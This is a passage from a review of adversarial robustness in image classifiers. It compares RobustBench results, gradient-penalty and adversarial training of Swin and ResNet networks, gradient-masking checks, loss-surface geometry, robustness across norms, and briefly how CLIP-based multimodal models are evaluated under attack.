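Other results in the study fit the trade-off poorly. MobileNet-0.50-160 was only 59.1% accurate, yet it was one of the most vulnerable networks. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were slightly more robust in L-infinity and generally more accurate. Su and colleagues found that a network's family mattered more for robustness than its size.

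They also found that attack success rates can give a misleading measure of robustness. The CW attack can be set to require that a wrong class's logit exceed all others by a given margin. With a margin of 40, it almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, because the range of logits differs between networks. Comparing success rates at that margin would therefore make a fragile network look robust.

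The study also tested how well attacks transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of networks. Adversarial examples made for the VGG networks transferred well to all the others, while those made for most other networks worked mainly within the same family. VGG16 was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no network with higher accuracy needed larger changes to be fooled. This agrees with VGG16's high average ACTS, but it doesn't explain why VGG16 lost so many labels under the small attacks of Wang and colleagues, because Su and colleagues measured distances to chosen wrong classes.

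### Robust accuracy since then

Adversarial training broke the frontier of 2018. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, give results for three architectures with and without it. Swin-B and Swin-L are two sizes of a vision transformer. The last column is the average sum of the absolute gradient entries, which estimates how fast an L-infinity attack can raise the loss:

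| Network and training | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.4% | 0% | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% | 57 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 84.8% | 0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 76.9% | 56.2% | 37 |
| Swin-L, ordinary | 86.1% | 0% | 2,408 |
| Swin-L, adversarial | 78.5% | 59.6% | 34 |

The adversarially trained Swin-L is more accurate than the undefended ResNet-50 and far more robust. Among the three defended networks, accuracy and robustness rise together. But within each architecture, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by between 7.6 and 12.4 points. The trade-off therefore holds within a given architecture, but not as the rule across architectures that Su and colleagues had presented.

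Swin-L's 59.6% was the best RobustBench result for ImageNet until 2024, when a method that filters small variations out of a network's internal signals raised the record by less than 0.1 points, to 59.64%. The defended Swin-L is still 19 points less accurate on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones. The best CIFAR-10 network on PyPI, a wide ResNet, has a similar drop of 20 points, from 93.7% to 73.7%, but under attacks with twice the L-infinity budget.

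*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports 2026 measurements of RobustBench networks somewhat below the record, tested on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures at 4/255. The table shows eight of these networks. "ConvStem" means that a short stack of convolution layers replaces the single layer that normally cuts the picture into patches.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered pictures | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
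|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, 2022 | 87.8 | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, 2024 | 68.9 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26.3 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 22.8 | 73.4% | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| XCiT-L12 | 103.8 | 75.8% | 52.1% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 28.6 | 73.4% | 55.1% | 50.1% |
| Swin-B, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 87.8 | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
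| ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | 50.3 | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |

Model size again explains little of the difference in robustness. ViT-S with ConvStem matches XCiT-L12 with less than a quarter of the parameters, and two Swin-B networks of identical size differ by 14 points. Across the models, accuracy is 21 to 37 points lower under AutoAttack than on unaltered images.

PGD with 100 steps overestimates robust accuracy by 2.3 to 6 points compared with AutoAttack. The error varies enough to affect rankings. The wide ResNet leads XCiT-S12 by 2.4 points under PGD but trails it by 0.7 points, or only seven images, under AutoAttack.

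### Training with natural gradients

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues wanted to know whether a network can become robust without ever seeing an attacked picture. They added a penalty on the size of the gradient to the ordinary loss:

training loss = 0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε / σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, and σ is 0.225, which accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. The last term contains the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so it estimates how much one FGSM step would increase the loss, without taking the step. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already written down this form of the penalty, but earlier researchers who tried such penalties on ImageNet got weak results.

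Training with the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which takes more computation than ordinary training but less than running PGD for every batch. On the same eight graphics processors, a batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 seconds with the penalty and 2.94 seconds with adversarial training that uses three steps of PGD. All three versions of Swin-B below began from an ordinary trained network:

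| Training of Swin-B | Unaltered pictures | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy and took 63% as long per batch. The difference between the two networks was 0.4 points at 1/255 and grew with the perturbation budget, but it stayed below ten points under PGD up to 32/255. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1.5 points.

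Another method that takes little compute, adversarial training with FGSM and a random start, failed during long training. After 57 epochs (passes through the training images), the network was 52% accurate under FGSM but 9.8% accurate under PGD with 100 steps. Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure on small images.

#### Why earlier penalties failed

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the earlier failures to ReLU units. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so training gets little usable information about how to shrink it. Swin transformers use a smooth unit, GELU, instead. To isolate the effect, the researchers replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50 and trained each version with both methods:

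| ResNet-50 | Gradient penalty: unaltered | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: unaltered | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |

Smooth units raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by one point with adversarial training. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because the training recipe was the same throughout.

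#### Checks for gradient masking

A method that shrinks gradients could hide them from an attack without making the network more robust, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks. They used AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, and doubling the iterations of its other attacks raised their success by only 0.02 points. The penalised network was 63.6% accurate on images altered using the adversarially trained network's gradients, but 54% accurate when PGD used its own gradients. If its gradients were masked, the other network's gradients would probably have produced the stronger attack. Accuracy also fell smoothly toward zero as the allowed perturbation grew.

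The checks make severe masking unlikely, but a later result is reason for some caution. This study is the source of network I3 in *Adversarial Frontiers*, which ranks first at 4/255 and fourth by area under the curve. AutoAttack's L2 curve fell further short of the strongest known attacks on I3 than on any of the other 29 networks in that comparison. If I3 is the network trained with the penalty, its lower rank by area under the curve is consistent with that network doing relatively worse at larger budgets.

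### Two robust networks with the same local geometry

The penalised and the adversarially trained Swin-B differ by more than four points in robust accuracy at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the shape of their loss surfaces at unaltered pictures to find out whether it shows the difference. Normalised curvature is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction divided by the length of its gradient. The table gives averages over 3,200 ImageNet pictures, with the standard deviation between pictures in brackets:

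| Measure at the unaltered picture | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length of the gradient | 28.7 (93.8) | 0.31 (0.67) | 0.31 (0.44) |
| Largest curvature | about 10⁶ (10⁷) | 0.79 (3.25) | 0.75 (1.71) |
| Normalised curvature | about 10⁴ (10⁵) | 2.15 (1.72) | 2.17 (1.83) |

All three measures separate the undefended network from the two robust ones by a wide margin, but they don't distinguish the robust networks from each other. Normalised curvature is even slightly higher for the more robust one.

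The large differences between pictures do not explain this, because averaging over 3,200 pictures would probably have revealed a difference of about 10% in gradient length. With 100 pictures, the number Weng and colleagues used for CLEVER on ImageNet, two networks would have to differ by about half the average for the difference to stand out from chance. Any geometric score that varies this much between pictures needs thousands of them, or picture-by-picture comparisons, to rank robust networks.

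The two networks do differ away from the unaltered picture. When the researchers followed the path from each picture to its attacked version, the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network. Its loss started slightly lower than the other network's but ended higher. The researchers suggest that the penalised network overfits to unaltered pictures, which is plausible because training penalised large gradients at those pictures.

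Another measure, the local linearity error, also showed the difference. For a point between two random changes within 4/255, it is the squared difference between the actual loss and the loss that a straight line would predict. It averaged 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ for the penalised network, 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the adversarially trained one, and 3.6 × 10⁻³ for the ordinary one.

These results count against scores that measure the slope only at the original picture, such as ACTS and the first step of DeepFool. Both divide an output gap by that slope, and the table doesn't include the gap, so they might still separate the two networks, but nobody has shown that they do. Scores that follow the attack, such as the adversarial hypervolume, are more likely to detect the difference. CLEVER also samples slopes away from the picture, but usually too far away to matter for most attacks.

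#### Gradients that follow edges

A robust network's gradients are also strongest along the edges of objects, whereas an undefended network's gradients look like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this by correlating the strength of the class gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edge there. The average correlation was −0.45 for the undefended network and +0.56 for both robust ones.

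To test whether this pattern causes robustness, they trained a Swin-B to align its class gradients with edges, without penalizing the gradients' size. It was 76.8% accurate on unaltered images and 35.0% accurate under AutoAttack. The undefended network's accuracy under attack was zero, so alignment clearly helps. But the new network had the highest correlation of all, +0.61, and much lower robust accuracy than the other two defended networks, so ranking the three by alignment would put the least robust one first.

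### Robustness in other norms

Most robust ImageNet networks are trained against L-infinity attacks. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) tested how well such networks resist L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training. They note that earlier research on adversarial training had concentrated on small datasets and ResNets. Changes to the architecture and training recipe, especially the use of ConvStem, improved robustness to L-infinity attacks and, even more, to the L1 and L2 attacks. ConvNeXt networks with ConvStem were the most robust to L-infinity attacks, while vision transformers with ConvStem generalized best to the other norms.

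The 2026 rankings in *Adversarial Frontiers* support this with independent tests. All ten of its ImageNet networks were trained against L-infinity attacks, and three of them (I4, I9 and I10) come from Singh and colleagues. These three rank in the top three by area under both the L-infinity and L2 curves, and in the top five for L0 and L1.

A highly ranked network can still have little robustness. All ten networks kept at least 27.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, but one of them fell to 15.5% at an L2 budget of 3.

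Robustness also differs widely between norms on small images. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap between norms of 23.5 percentage points for ten leading L-infinity-trained networks on CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that the size of this gap depends partly on architecture, so the CIFAR-10 figure is a poor estimate for ImageNet.

### CLIP and multimodal models

Robust accuracy requires a list of classes, which CLIP lacks. To use it as a classifier, an evaluator writes one description for each class and takes the best match as the prediction. The decision boundary depends on these descriptions, so adding a class or rewording a description can change an image's minimal perturbation even though the network stays the same. A report of CLIP's robust accuracy therefore has to include the descriptions as well as the norm and the budget.

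Many multimodal models pass the output of a CLIP-type image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. The evaluator must decide what counts as an error, since a written answer can be wrong in many ways. A multiple-choice test avoids most of this problem. An attacker can follow gradients through the whole model, or attack only the encoder by altering the picture so that its embedding (the list of numbers the encoder produces) moves away from the original. Attacking only the encoder doesn't require a question, and the same altered picture might mislead several models that share the encoder.

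Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of CLIP's regions, but that doesn't measure how much accuracy CLIP keeps under attack. Measures that divide an output gap by a slope would work for CLIP once the descriptions are fixed. For a model that writes free text, the gap would first need a definition, for instance the difference between the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer.

### Geometric measures on robust networks

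Few geometric measures have results for robust ImageNet networks. The table lists the most relevant tests of each:

| Measure | Tests | Robust ImageNet networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length and loss curvature | Swin-B with three kinds of training | Yes, two |
| Dimension of class regions | 13 ImageNet networks | Yes, several |
| CLEVER | 18 ImageNet networks of Su and colleagues | No |
| ACTS | Inception v3, ResNet-50, VGG16 | No |
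| Attacks in random subspaces | ResNet-50 | No |
| RDI | Networks for datasets up to Tiny-ImageNet | No, only smaller robust networks |
| Curvature of the decision boundary | Two CIFAR-10 networks | No |
| Gradient alignment, steps-to-failure | Three Fashion-MNIST networks | No |
| Count of orthogonal directions, displacement of hidden activations | MNIST networks | No |

A test that includes both defended and undefended networks can make a measure look better than it is. AutoAttack separates the two groups completely at 4/255, and so do gradient length and curvature. It is harder to rank defended networks whose robust accuracies are within a few points of each other.

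RDI has come closest to passing such a test, though only on small images. *Auto-ART* compares RDI's ranking of the ten CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack's and finds a Kendall correlation of 0.82, so the two rankings agree on the order of about 41 of the 45 pairs. Repeating the comparison on the 30 ImageNet networks in RobustBench would take little computation, since RDI needs no attack and the AutoAttack results already exist.
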